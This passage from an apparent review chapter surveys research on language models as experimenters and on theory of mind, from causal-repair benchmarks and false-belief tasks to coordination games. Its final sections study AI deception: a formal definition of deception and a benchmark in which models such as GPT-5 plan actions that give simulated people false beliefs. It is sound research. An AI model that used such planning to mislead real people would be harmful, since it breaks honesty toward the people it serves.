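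A short program with a fixed procedure repaired 51% of the worlds, almost as many as the best language model, GPT-6 Astra, which repaired 53%. The program takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of one or two. It had some advantages, since it kept all its data and never had to describe an experiment in words, but it explained causes poorly.

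The worlds contain nine kinds of causal trap. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed, whether or not the explanation also passed. The figures for Opus come from a larger set of 540 worlds.

| What makes the cause hard to find | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control changes only the reported outcome | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
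| The records leave out some units selectively | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| A correlate of the outcome looks like its cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| The records point in the wrong direction | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Only a middle dose works | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Two independent causes both need repair | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

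For the GPT models, each row represents 18 attempts, so 6% is a single success. In the last kind of world, the agent also has to repair a second cause. Opus wrote the right policy for the subgroups three times, but left out the other repair each time. The short program repaired no worlds of the last two kinds either. The difficulty common to these failures is that an agent that finds one real cause sees the output improve, and still has to notice that part of the loss remains unexplained.

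### Where the investigations break down

Chen and colleagues used the hidden model to grade every experiment and see how far each investigation got. Most open-weight models separately tested a control that acts on the real cause in fewer than half of the worlds. Opus did so in 59%, but tested every such control in the helpful direction in only 44%. The two GPT models reached that stage in almost 90% of worlds, but ran a working repair in only about half. When they didn't, they usually lacked a second control or the right dose.

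Once a model had run a working repair, it recommended that repair 95% of the time. So the models rarely overlooked a success, and their main difficulty was deciding what to try. However, only 55% of the working repairs came with an acceptable explanation of the cause.

Memory was part of the difficulty for some models. When they could see the full history instead of just their notes, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and that of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, rose from 4% to 19%. GPT-6.1 Sol didn't improve. Doubling the number of experiments to 30 raised Opus's acceptance rate from 17% to 30%.

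The models did far better in a second set of tasks, where they were told what to compare, for example whether one named variable affects another. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on the simplest of these questions in at least one set-up, while guessing gave about 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among them, although it almost never repaired a system. This fits the view that choosing the comparison is the hard part, but the two sets differ in other ways too. The second has no hidden variables, and its variables take a few named values instead of continuous ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, was among the weaker models on the second set's harder questions, so the two sets may require rather different skills.

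### When background knowledge is no guide

Chen and colleagues assign the causal roles at random, so the same realistic name may belong to the real cause in one greenhouse and to a useless control in another. This prevents a model from succeeding by recalling what usually damages leaves, which was the main worry about written causal questions. Invented words would also prevent this, and familiar names may mislead an agent into testing the wrong things first. Replacing the names with X1 to X25 would show how much of the failure comes from their familiarity.

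The random roles also prevent the agent from using prior knowledge of the field, which real investigators depend on. Testing 25 controls one at a time, in both directions, would take 50 experiments, but the agent has only 15. A grower would start by ruling out most of the controls from experience. The agent has to narrow the search in some other way, most obviously by using the records, which helps explain why a program that starts from correlations does so well. A low score is good evidence that a model is poor at investigating an unfamiliar system from scratch, but weaker evidence about how it would do in a field it knows. Chen and colleagues suggest adding worlds where knowledge of the field narrows the search without giving away the answer.

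The models do know the field of AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model or expert only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end processor. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, so it could reach in about 17 hours a result that took the expert 40. The uncertainty range is wide (1.15 to 4.37), and Opus refused one of the eight problems.

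The same model thus outdid specialists at designing machine learning experiments but made an acceptable diagnosis in only 17% of the invented systems. Background knowledge is a likely reason, but there may be others. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and an easily measured score, and a researcher can raise a score without knowing why a change worked. In the invented systems, the model had to give an explanation, and stopping at the first improvement often led to a poor result.

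Neither study covers everything that makes real experiments difficult. For example, the invented systems have no measurement error. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes it, along with hidden confounders and selection bias. *CausaLab* (2026) adds the problem of applying a finding to a new case, by having agents experiment on one crystal and predict the behaviour of another.

### Habits that models share with people

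Some weaknesses of language models as experimenters are familiar from psychology. In the blicket test, a machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Under an "or" rule, any one blicket is enough, while under an "and" rule, all the blickets must be on the machine together. Suppose two of four objects are blickets and the rule is "and". Someone who tests each object alone will never see the machine light up, and may conclude that none of them is a blicket.

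In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned this into a text game. The models did worse with "and" rules than with "or" rules, although a program that always chose the most informative action solved both perfectly in about the same number of steps. Adults also prefer "or" rules, whereas four-year-olds accept an "and" rule when the evidence supports it. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect the models learned the preference from text written by adults.

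The models also received the program's experiments, which contained all the information needed for the answer. All of them improved on "and" rules, but most still made mistakes. A model can interpret evidence well and still be bad at collecting it. DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score with this data, but its own experiments were sometimes less informative than random ones.

GPT-5, released in 2025, did much better. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 306 adults and six models on the same kind of machine, with four objects. Among the adults who could run their own tests, 34 of 51 found both the objects and the rule when the rule was "and", and 48 of 51 did when it was "or". GPT-5 solved 22 of 24 "and" trials and all 24 "or" trials. The other five models solved between 1 and 15 of the "and" trials. Some of the best adults needed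 fewer tests than GPT-5, but this game is simple enough that a strong model can now match or beat the average adult.

In the human experiments with "and" rules, 69% of people who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12% succeeded. Samiei and colleagues conclude that planning an experiment helps only if you see its outcome.

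Models don't share every human bias. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 models with people on written questions about two causes of one effect. When the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present makes the other less likely. For example, if an admitted student is known to be talented, it is less likely that they also worked hard. People tend to lower their estimate of the other cause too little, but most of the models didn't make that error. The models reasoned more by rule, while people seemed to allow for causes that the question hadn't mentioned.

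Confirmation bias is another habit that affects the choice of experiments. In a classic task from 1960, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may test 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and get a yes each time. The actual rule is any increasing numbers, which a test such as 1, 2, 3 would help to reveal. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave 11 models similar puzzles and found that they mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Those that more often tried to break their guess found the rule more often. (Tests that fit a guess aren't always a mistake, because they can expose a guess that is too broad, but the rules in this study were mostly broad ones.)

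Models did better when given prompts that psychologists had devised for people. One told the model to make each new triple the opposite of the last in some respect, and another asked it to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models to imitate the behaviour the prompts had produced. The trained models tested their guesses more critically even without the prompts, and also did better on the blicket test, which was not part of that training.

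## Tests of whether language models track what others believe

To predict what a greenhouse will do, an investigator has to find its hidden causes. When the system is a person, the most important hidden causes are what that person believes and wants. Psychologists call the ability to work these out, and to predict behaviour from them, theory of mind. The term comes from a 1978 article in which Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it. A small causal model captures the idea:

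world → what the person sees or hears → belief → action ← desire

Most everyday beliefs are true, so "people look for things where they are" usually predicts behaviour as well as "people look for things where they believe them to be". As with the coin and the end wall in CoinRun, the two rules give different predictions only in unusual cases. The false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983, creates such a case. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. John did not see this, so he should still believe the cat is in the basket and look for it there.

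In a true-belief control, John watches Mark move the cat, so he should look for it in the box. A good test needs both stories, because a rule such as "pick the first hiding place" gives the right answer to the false-belief story without considering John at all. The two stories differ only in what John saw, so someone who answers both correctly has probably taken that into account.

### Kosinski's 40 tasks

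*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested 11 language models on 40 false-belief tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote new stories for the tasks, so that the models couldn't have read them in training. Half the tasks involved a moved object and half a container with the wrong label.

In one of Kosinski's false-belief tasks, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, doesn't look inside, and reads the label. The model had to complete two sentences, one about what Sam would see if she opened the bag (popcorn) and one about what she tells a friend she has found (chocolate). In three control stories, Sam's belief was true because she looked inside, the label was correct, or a cousin she believed told her to ignore the label. A model that always used the label to complete the sentence about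 what Sam tells her friend could pass the original story, but would fail when Sam had looked inside or heard from her cousin. Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, making eight stories with two sentences each. A model solved the task only if it completed all 16 sentences correctly, which random guessing between the two foods would achieve on average once in 65,536 attempts.

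GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds had solved in earlier studies. GPT-3.5 and the last version of GPT-3 solved 20%, and the smaller and older models solved none. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. The first version of the study, from February 2023, had no true-belief controls. Scores fell when Kosinski added them and revised the tasks.

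### Small changes that broke the answers

One reason for the revision was a quick reply from Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Ullman took two of Kosinski's stories and changed a detail so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. GPT-3.5 mostly went on giving the old answer:

| Change to the story | Probability of the old, now wrong, answer |
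|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat moves from a glass chest to a clear plastic box | 94% |
| The cat sits *on* the basket and then *on* the box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

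Even formatting could change the model's answer. When asked what Sam loves eating in the transparent-bag story, the model gave popcorn, the right answer, a probability of 58%. An extra space in the middle of the story apparently made chocolate the more likely answer.

Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. A machine that gets a hundred sums like 5 × 5 right but fails on 213 × 261 has not learned to multiply, even though its average is above 99%. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Ullman tested the version of GPT-3 that solved 20% of Kosinski's final tasks, so the two studies largely agree on that model once the controls are included. They left open whether GPT-4's score of 75% showed an ability to track beliefs.

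### People also fail the altered stories

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with a total of 1,907 people. On ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones, the models and the people all scored close to perfect. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining why characters in short stories say odd things, but worse at recognising a faux pas.

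In one faux pas story, Jill has just bought and put up new curtains when her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. The GPT models usually replied that the story didn't make this clear, and they said that the speaker knew in only 2 of 349 responses. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. It had made the inference but had avoided giving a definite answer. LLaMA2 had outscored people on the original questions, where the right answer was always "no", but further tests suggested that it simply tended to assume ignorance. The original scores had therefore underrated GPT-4, the better model, and overrated LLaMA2.

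Strachan and colleagues also tried changes like Ullman's. The GPT models did badly again, but 757 people failed on half of the changes too. This weakens Ullman's case, which depends on the changes being trivial for anyone with a theory of mind. The result doesn't show that people and models fail for the same reason. A respondent might stick to the familiar plot or not think about what transparency implies.

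### The step from seeing to believing

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step that models miss by spelling out one inference at a time. In their stories, a character reads an incorrect label on a transparent container, and the model answers with either the labelled contents or the real ones. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each version.

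| What the story makes explicit | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| It is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Guessing would give 50%, so at 20% GPT-4 was systematically following the label. Once the story said that the character recognised the contents, GPT-4 usually drew the right conclusion about what she believed. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, take this as evidence that many of the errors come from gaps in a model's knowledge of the physical world rather than from a failure to represent beliefs. A model that learns only from text may have such gaps because it has no visual experience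 of things like transparent plastic bags.

That is only partly convincing. Stating the purely physical fact that anyone can see inside made no difference. Spelling out the step from looking at something to recognising it helped most, and Pi and colleagues regard such inferences as arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. But the sentence that did this also nearly states the answer, since someone who recognises ice cream presumably believes that it is ice cream. Still, GPT-4 could clearly use a belief that contradicted the label, and its difficulty was in inferring what a person believes from what they see.

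### How current models compare

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which reasoned before answering. On five of the seven kinds of change, Claude averaged 100%, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini 90%, and GPT-5 85%. With its reasoning turned off, Claude scored 70%. There were only two stories of each kind, so small differences between models mean little. The gain from reasoning leads de Haan and colleagues to conclude that it makes models more reliable at finding the right answer, but doesn't give them a fundamentally new ability.

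Almost every model failed the other two changes. When the containers for a moved object were transparent, only GPT-5 earned even partial credit, and when the object was *on* the containers, every model scored zero. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower would be in plain view when Adu came back. Yet Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 got full marks when a transparent container carried the wrong label, so they don't always overlook transparency. The question may also be ambiguous, because "where will Adu look?" could mean where Adu looks first. Human scores would have helped to settle this, but the study had none for these stories.

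*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 8,513 entries covering 46 kinds of task. The best of the 22 models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%, and most of the older kinds of question are now too easy to separate the leading models. The models again had the most trouble with the first step in tracking beliefs, working out what another person perceives. The median model scored only about 20% on these questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Current models can probably do better, because the median includes models from 2023 and the models had to answer with a single letter, without any written reasoning.

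A correct final answer may also hide mistakes about other beliefs in the story. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box but wrongly say that Bob thinks *Alice* believes it is in the basket. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether models can list every relevant belief in 895 stories and, separately, classify beliefs from a prepared list. The best F1 score for listing was 61.63%, and the best accuracy for classifying was 85.95%. Models had particular difficulty deciding which characters had access to a piece of information. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers, after the researchers had checked its work against human answers for 21 stories, so some of the models' apparent errors may be disagreements with Claude.

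*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 613 people and 41 open-weight models on stories about a moved object. Each person completed one story, and only 82.7% of their answers were correct. The best model got 74.5% and the average was 56.4%. Just 14 of the models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The result is a poor guide to the best systems of 2026, because the models were fairly small and were scored on the probability of the next word, without any reasoning. It is more relevant to where human theory of mind comes from. If the statistics of language were enough to explain it, a model's word probabilities should account for people's answers. No model's probabilities fully did, although those of larger models came closer.

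Stories also make the model an onlooker, whereas *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) made it a player in games. In one game, the player was an employee who repeatedly chose whether to work or shirk, while the employer, a program that adapted to the player's choices, chose whether to inspect. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round, which was not significantly different from the average of the 67 people who played. GPT-4.1 averaged only 18.5, but 27.8 when prompted to predict the employer's choice first. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

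These scores avoid the problem of familiar stories, but they don't measure theory of mind directly. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer raised its score from 14.2 points to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from varying its choices more.

### How a model links people to what they know

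A model could also answer correctly through a shortcut, without representing the character's belief, so researchers have looked inside the networks. A probe for beliefs has to be tested on stories where belief and reality differ. If Sam's belief about what is in the bag is true, a probe that detects the bag's contents scores as well as one that detects what Sam thinks. Kosinski cites a study that accurately decoded other people's beliefs from language models' activity, though decoding alone doesn't establish that the models use the information.

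Edits provide stronger evidence. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B answers questions about very simple stories. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. They found that the model works roughly as follows:

1. While reading, it labels each character, object and drink as first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup alongside the label for the drink.
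2. When it reaches the question, it uses the labels for Carla and the cup to find the matching drink, which is the second one.
3. It looks back to the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

To test this account, they wrote another story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They then copied the model's activity just before its answer from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it from a layer after the 56th, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, so by that point the model had already retrieved the drink. When they copied it from any layer between the 34th and the 52nd, the answer changed to "beer", which isn't the right answer to either story. Their account predicts this, because the copied activity meant "the first drink", and the first drink in the coffee story was Bob's beer.

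When a story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model creates another link, which lets it use what Carla knows to answer questions about Bob. Prakash and colleagues also found that the model uses the mechanism on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories.

This is strong evidence that the model has a systematic way of keeping track of who knows what. A model that relied on remembered stories would be very unlikely to answer "beer". But nobody in the simple stories holds a false belief, because nobody moves or replaces anything. Each character either knows what a container holds or doesn't. The stories also state who can see whom, so the model doesn't have to make the inference that the altered stories require. The researchers analysed only questions that the model answered correctly, so the mechanism doesn't explain its mistakes.

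Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, offer weaker evidence about beliefs in conversation. They had a small model read a negotiation over food, water and firewood, inserted the activity of one of its layers into a second copy of the model, and asked that copy what the negotiators believed, wanted and intended. The answers were generally best when the activity came from an early layer, but accuracy on beliefs never exceeded about 28%. Activity from the very first layer worked nearly as well as activity from the best one. Because first-layer activity is still close to the text, the second copy may have worked out the answers from the text.

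Wording affects the answers even when the facts of the story stay the same. Trott and colleagues ended some stories with "John thinks the book is in the…" and others with "John looks for the book in the…". Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "thinks". This may be reasonable in people, because we often say that someone "thinks" something when we suspect it isn't true. But testing with a single phrasing gives an unreliable estimate of what a model can do. It is less clear how the internal links change when a change of wording alters the answer. Repeating the coffee and tea edits on pairs of stories that differ only in phrasing would help to find out.

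### Memorised plots, a fragile ability or poor tests

The simplest sceptical view is that models match each story to ones they have read. Claude's mistake about the flower looks very much like this kind of matching. Ullman adds that the same score can mean different things for a child and a machine, because we also know something about how each might have reached it. A child who passes the test hasn't read thousands of descriptions of it. Testing models on new stories only partly solves the problem, since these usually change the names and objects but keep the plot.

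But matching alone doesn't explain the other results well. Pi and colleagues point out that their added sentences didn't make the stories any more like the familiar ones, yet GPT-4's score rose from 20% to 90%. The mechanism in Llama-3-70B works on positions and would apply to any names and drinks. GPT-5 did as well as or better than people in games that have no plot to remember.

At the other extreme, the models may have an ability much like ours that the tests measure badly. According to Pi and colleagues, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that altered stories add extra demands, which can hide the ability a test is meant to measure. The faux pas questions did hide what GPT-4 could infer, and people's failures on the altered stories suggest that some of the questions are poor. Keller and Eisenmann suggest that a system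 which knows the world only through language may also express theory of mind differently from people. That is plausible, but hard to test unless somebody specifies in advance which mistakes such a system should make.

The evidence best fits a real but fragile ability to track what others believe. Current models usually predict well what someone will do once it is clear what that person believes. They are less reliable at working out the belief from what the person could see, and this weakness appears in the stories with glass containers, the questions about perception and the lists of who knows what. Badly written questions about perception could produce the same pattern, so the leading models and a group of people need to answer questions about the same new stories.

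If the weakness is real, it would matter in everyday use. Suppose an AI assistant moves a shared file while a colleague is on leave, and the team's page shows the new location at the top. The assistant might correctly remember that nobody told the colleague about the move, but wrongly predict that the colleague will look in the old folder.

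## Using beliefs about other minds to coordinate, persuade and deceive

An assistant may correctly predict that a colleague will look in the old folder, but it still has to act on that prediction, for instance by sending the new link. People usually act on such predictions without noticing the extra step, but language models often fail to, so a model's answers about what somebody believes can be a poor guide to how it will treat them.

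### From what someone knows to what they will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this step with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould, will she pay or report it, and, if she paid, was that reasonable? Mary can't see into the can, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know, she will pay, and paying is reasonable. Guessing would be right half the time on each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes some models added after 2024.

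| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

A score of 15.3% means that GPT-4o usually judged people as if they had known what only the reader knew. Asking it to reason step by step helped only partly. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o reasoned that her neighbour would keep away because of the snake. Reminding the models of their own answer to the first question helped more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2% on judgement. Claude could evidently use the fact that Mary didn't know, but often failed to do so without the reminder.

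The first column probably makes the gap look larger than it is. The person is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the first question is always "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" would score well. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, got 91.8% on that question and 22.1% on behaviour. Matching stories in which Mary has seen the mould would show how much of the first score comes from this tendency.

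### Responding to a partner

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most tests of theory of mind have a more basic fault. These tests measure *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting what others think or do, but not *functional* theory of mind, which is adapting one's behaviour to them. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who can predict others' thoughts and actions will use those predictions, but nobody can assume this of a language model.

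Their main example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays the same move for 100 rounds. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A good player soon wins every round, while random play averages 0, 1 point a round below the best possible score. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.7% of the time. If it had always played the winning reply to its own prediction, it would have fallen 0.05 points a round short of the best score, but it fell 0.54 short. The largest Llama 2 model predicted equally well but fell 0.97 short, about the same as random play. A simple program that learned from past rounds fell 0.08 short.

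Predicting "rock" after a long run of rocks takes no insight into anyone's mind, so this is a very limited form of theory of mind, which makes the failure to play paper more striking. Llama 3 70B still fell 0.24 short even when Riemer and colleagues gave it the opponent's actual next move, so prediction was not its main problem.

The models' random play can be defended as the standard game-theoretic solution, because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that this makes sense against an ideal opponent, but it never takes advantage of a predictable one. The defence is also less relevant to assistants, because most people who use them aren't their opponents.

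A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. It fell only 0.07 short, although just 64% of its predictions were right. So inaccurate predictions don't prove that a model can't adapt, either. But against an opponent that reacted to its moves, the same model fell 0.91 short.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar failure in a game where two players do best by taking turns at getting their preferred option. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate, but kept choosing its own favourite. It coordinated better when prompted to predict the partner's move before choosing. The book gives three possible explanations for such failures. A model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not apply it unprompted, or its representation of the other player's belief may be disconnected from its choice of action. The success of reminders supports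 the second explanation in some cases. Researchers could test the third by editing the represented belief while the model plays, but the book identifies no such experiment.

The gap between answering questions about beliefs and acting on them also appears in longer tasks. *EnactToM* (2026) has 300 tasks for teams of agents, usually three, in a simulated environment. On the hard tasks, seven leading models averaged 45% on questions about beliefs, but no model completed any task three times out of three. Gemini Pro answered 63.3% of the belief questions correctly and succeeded in 6.7% of individual attempts. These figures don't isolate how well models use beliefs, because an agent can fail a long task for many other reasons.

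### Planning what somebody will see

A fairer comparison uses the same situations for the questions and the actions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of beliefs to bring about in other people. The models couldn't tell anyone anything, but they could move people and objects between rooms, put objects in containers, or change an object's state, such as a laptop's charge.

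In one example, Olivia must believe that the laptop is in the break room, while the laptop is really in the reception and Olivia is in the cafeteria. The solution is to:

1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception while she can't see it.

The model can't set Olivia's belief directly, so it has to control what she sees. Other goals concern beliefs about beliefs, such as making one person wrongly think that another knows where an object is. The 600 tasks were set in places such as a hospital and a wedding reception, and each combined up to three goals. Forty people recruited online each did 15 tasks in a drag-and-drop version.

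For every task, the models also answered written questions about a story in which the same goals had been met. They passed only if all their answers were right. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed.

| | Bringing about true beliefs | Bringing about false beliefs | Answering questions about the false-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 89.4 | 54.8 | not tested |
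| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

The four stronger models did about equally well on the questions, but their success at bringing about false beliefs ranged from 34% to 80%. Gemini had the lowest success rate of the four, although it was the best at answering the questions. The gap between answering and acting had disappeared in GPT-5, which even brought about the required beliefs in 74 of the 102 false-belief tasks where it got a question wrong. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, but suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at tasks that require acting. The gap is therefore not a fixed property of language models.

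Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, brought about true beliefs as often as people did but succeeded in only one of the 440 false-belief tasks. True beliefs often form if everyone stays and watches, but to create a false one, the planner has to make sure that a particular person misses the relevant event.

GPT-5's lead over people should be treated with some caution. The participants were paid about £9 an hour, and people with more experience or more at stake might do better. The participants' scores also varied less between settings than GPT-5's did, although the underlying tasks were the same. The characters went wherever the planner sent them and never became suspicious, so they were much easier to manage than real people.

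### Choosing the same word without communicating

Coordination requires a player to work out what a partner will do when the partner is trying to work out the same thing. In a game devised by Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, two copies of a model see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" and have to choose the same one without communicating. The prompt tells one copy that it is a tailor and the other that it is a surgeon. The expected choice depends on who knows what:

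- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the surgeon has no reason to think of sewing and should choose "scalpel". The tailor should anticipate this and choose it too.
- If neither knows, a word linked to either profession is a poor bet, so both should choose "bicycle".

The study tested 14 models, most of them fairly small, in 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices almost every time in the first two situations. When just one player knew the other's profession, most of the other models made the expected choices in only 20% to 30% of games. If both players picked at random, they would agree on the expected word in about 6% of games. Most failures occurred because the informed player chose "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon knew the other player was a tailor.

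When neither player knew the other's profession, almost every model failed unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. Even with that prompt, most succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games. Usually at least one player picked the word for its own profession. In many failures, the model's written reasoning correctly described what both players knew, but the model still chose the wrong word. Riemer and colleagues describe the same gap.

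The study has only ten sets of words and no human comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word sets, which may have made it easier for Gemini to guess the intended answers. And players can agree without thinking about each other's knowledge. For example, two copies that always pick the alphabetically first word would both choose "bicycle" and succeed in the third situation. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, points to simulations in which simple automata learn to coordinate, although they follow a few fixed rules and represent nobody's beliefs. Success in all three situations is better evidence that players are considering each other's knowledge, because no single habit of this kind produces "stitches", "scalpel" and "bicycle".

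### When a false belief is the result of deception

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself, so causing a false belief by accident is not deception. They use a causal model that includes the agents' decisions and payoffs. The definitions refer only to behaviour, so researchers can apply them to an AI system without first settling whether it has a mind. An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. Roughly, according to *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent *intends* an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

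That paper illustrates the idea with a defender who may be strong or weak. In a simplified version with invented payoffs, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and knows whether it is, but its neighbour doesn't. The neighbour wants to attack a weak army and avoid a strong one. The army can hold its position or retreat. Peace adds 2 to the army's payoff, and holding the position subtracts 1.

The neighbour attacks an army that retreats but not one that holds, since nine out of ten armies are strong. A weak army therefore holds, because it gets 2 − 1 = 1 by holding and 0 by retreating. To test whether it holds in order to prevent an attack, we fix the neighbour's action with do(no attack). The army would then retreat, because it would get 2 by retreating and only 1 by holding. So it was holding to prevent the attack. The neighbour acts as it would if it had seen that the army was strong, and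 the army knows it is weak, so the army is deceiving its neighbour.

Changing the army's reasons or its knowledge changes the verdict:

| Army that holds its position | Would it retreat if peace were guaranteed? | Does it believe it is strong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, and knows it | Yes | No | Deception |
| Weak, but its own officers have told it that it is strong | Yes | Yes | An honest mistake |
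| Weak, and knows it, but has to stay for the harvest | No | No | Misleading by accident |
| Strong, and knows it | Yes | Yes | An honest signal |

The neighbour sees the same thing in all four cases and draws the same conclusion. An observer therefore cannot identify deception from the army's actions alone, and also has to find out what the army believed and what it would have done if the outcome had been certain.

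This makes the definition testable in principle, but applying it to a real AI system is harder. A tester has to guarantee an outcome in a way that the system responds to, and the verdict may depend on which alternative actions the tester considers. The definition also leaves out some conduct that people might call dishonest, such as keeping quiet to leave someone ignorant without giving them a false belief.

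When GPT-5 moves the laptop without Olivia's knowledge, it deliberately gives her a false belief that it doesn't share. But the researchers assigned that goal, and Olivia is only a set of entries in a program. Slater and colleagues tested whether models can plan a deception, and they say their results don't show when a model would be inclined to pursue one.

### The same ability can help or manipulate

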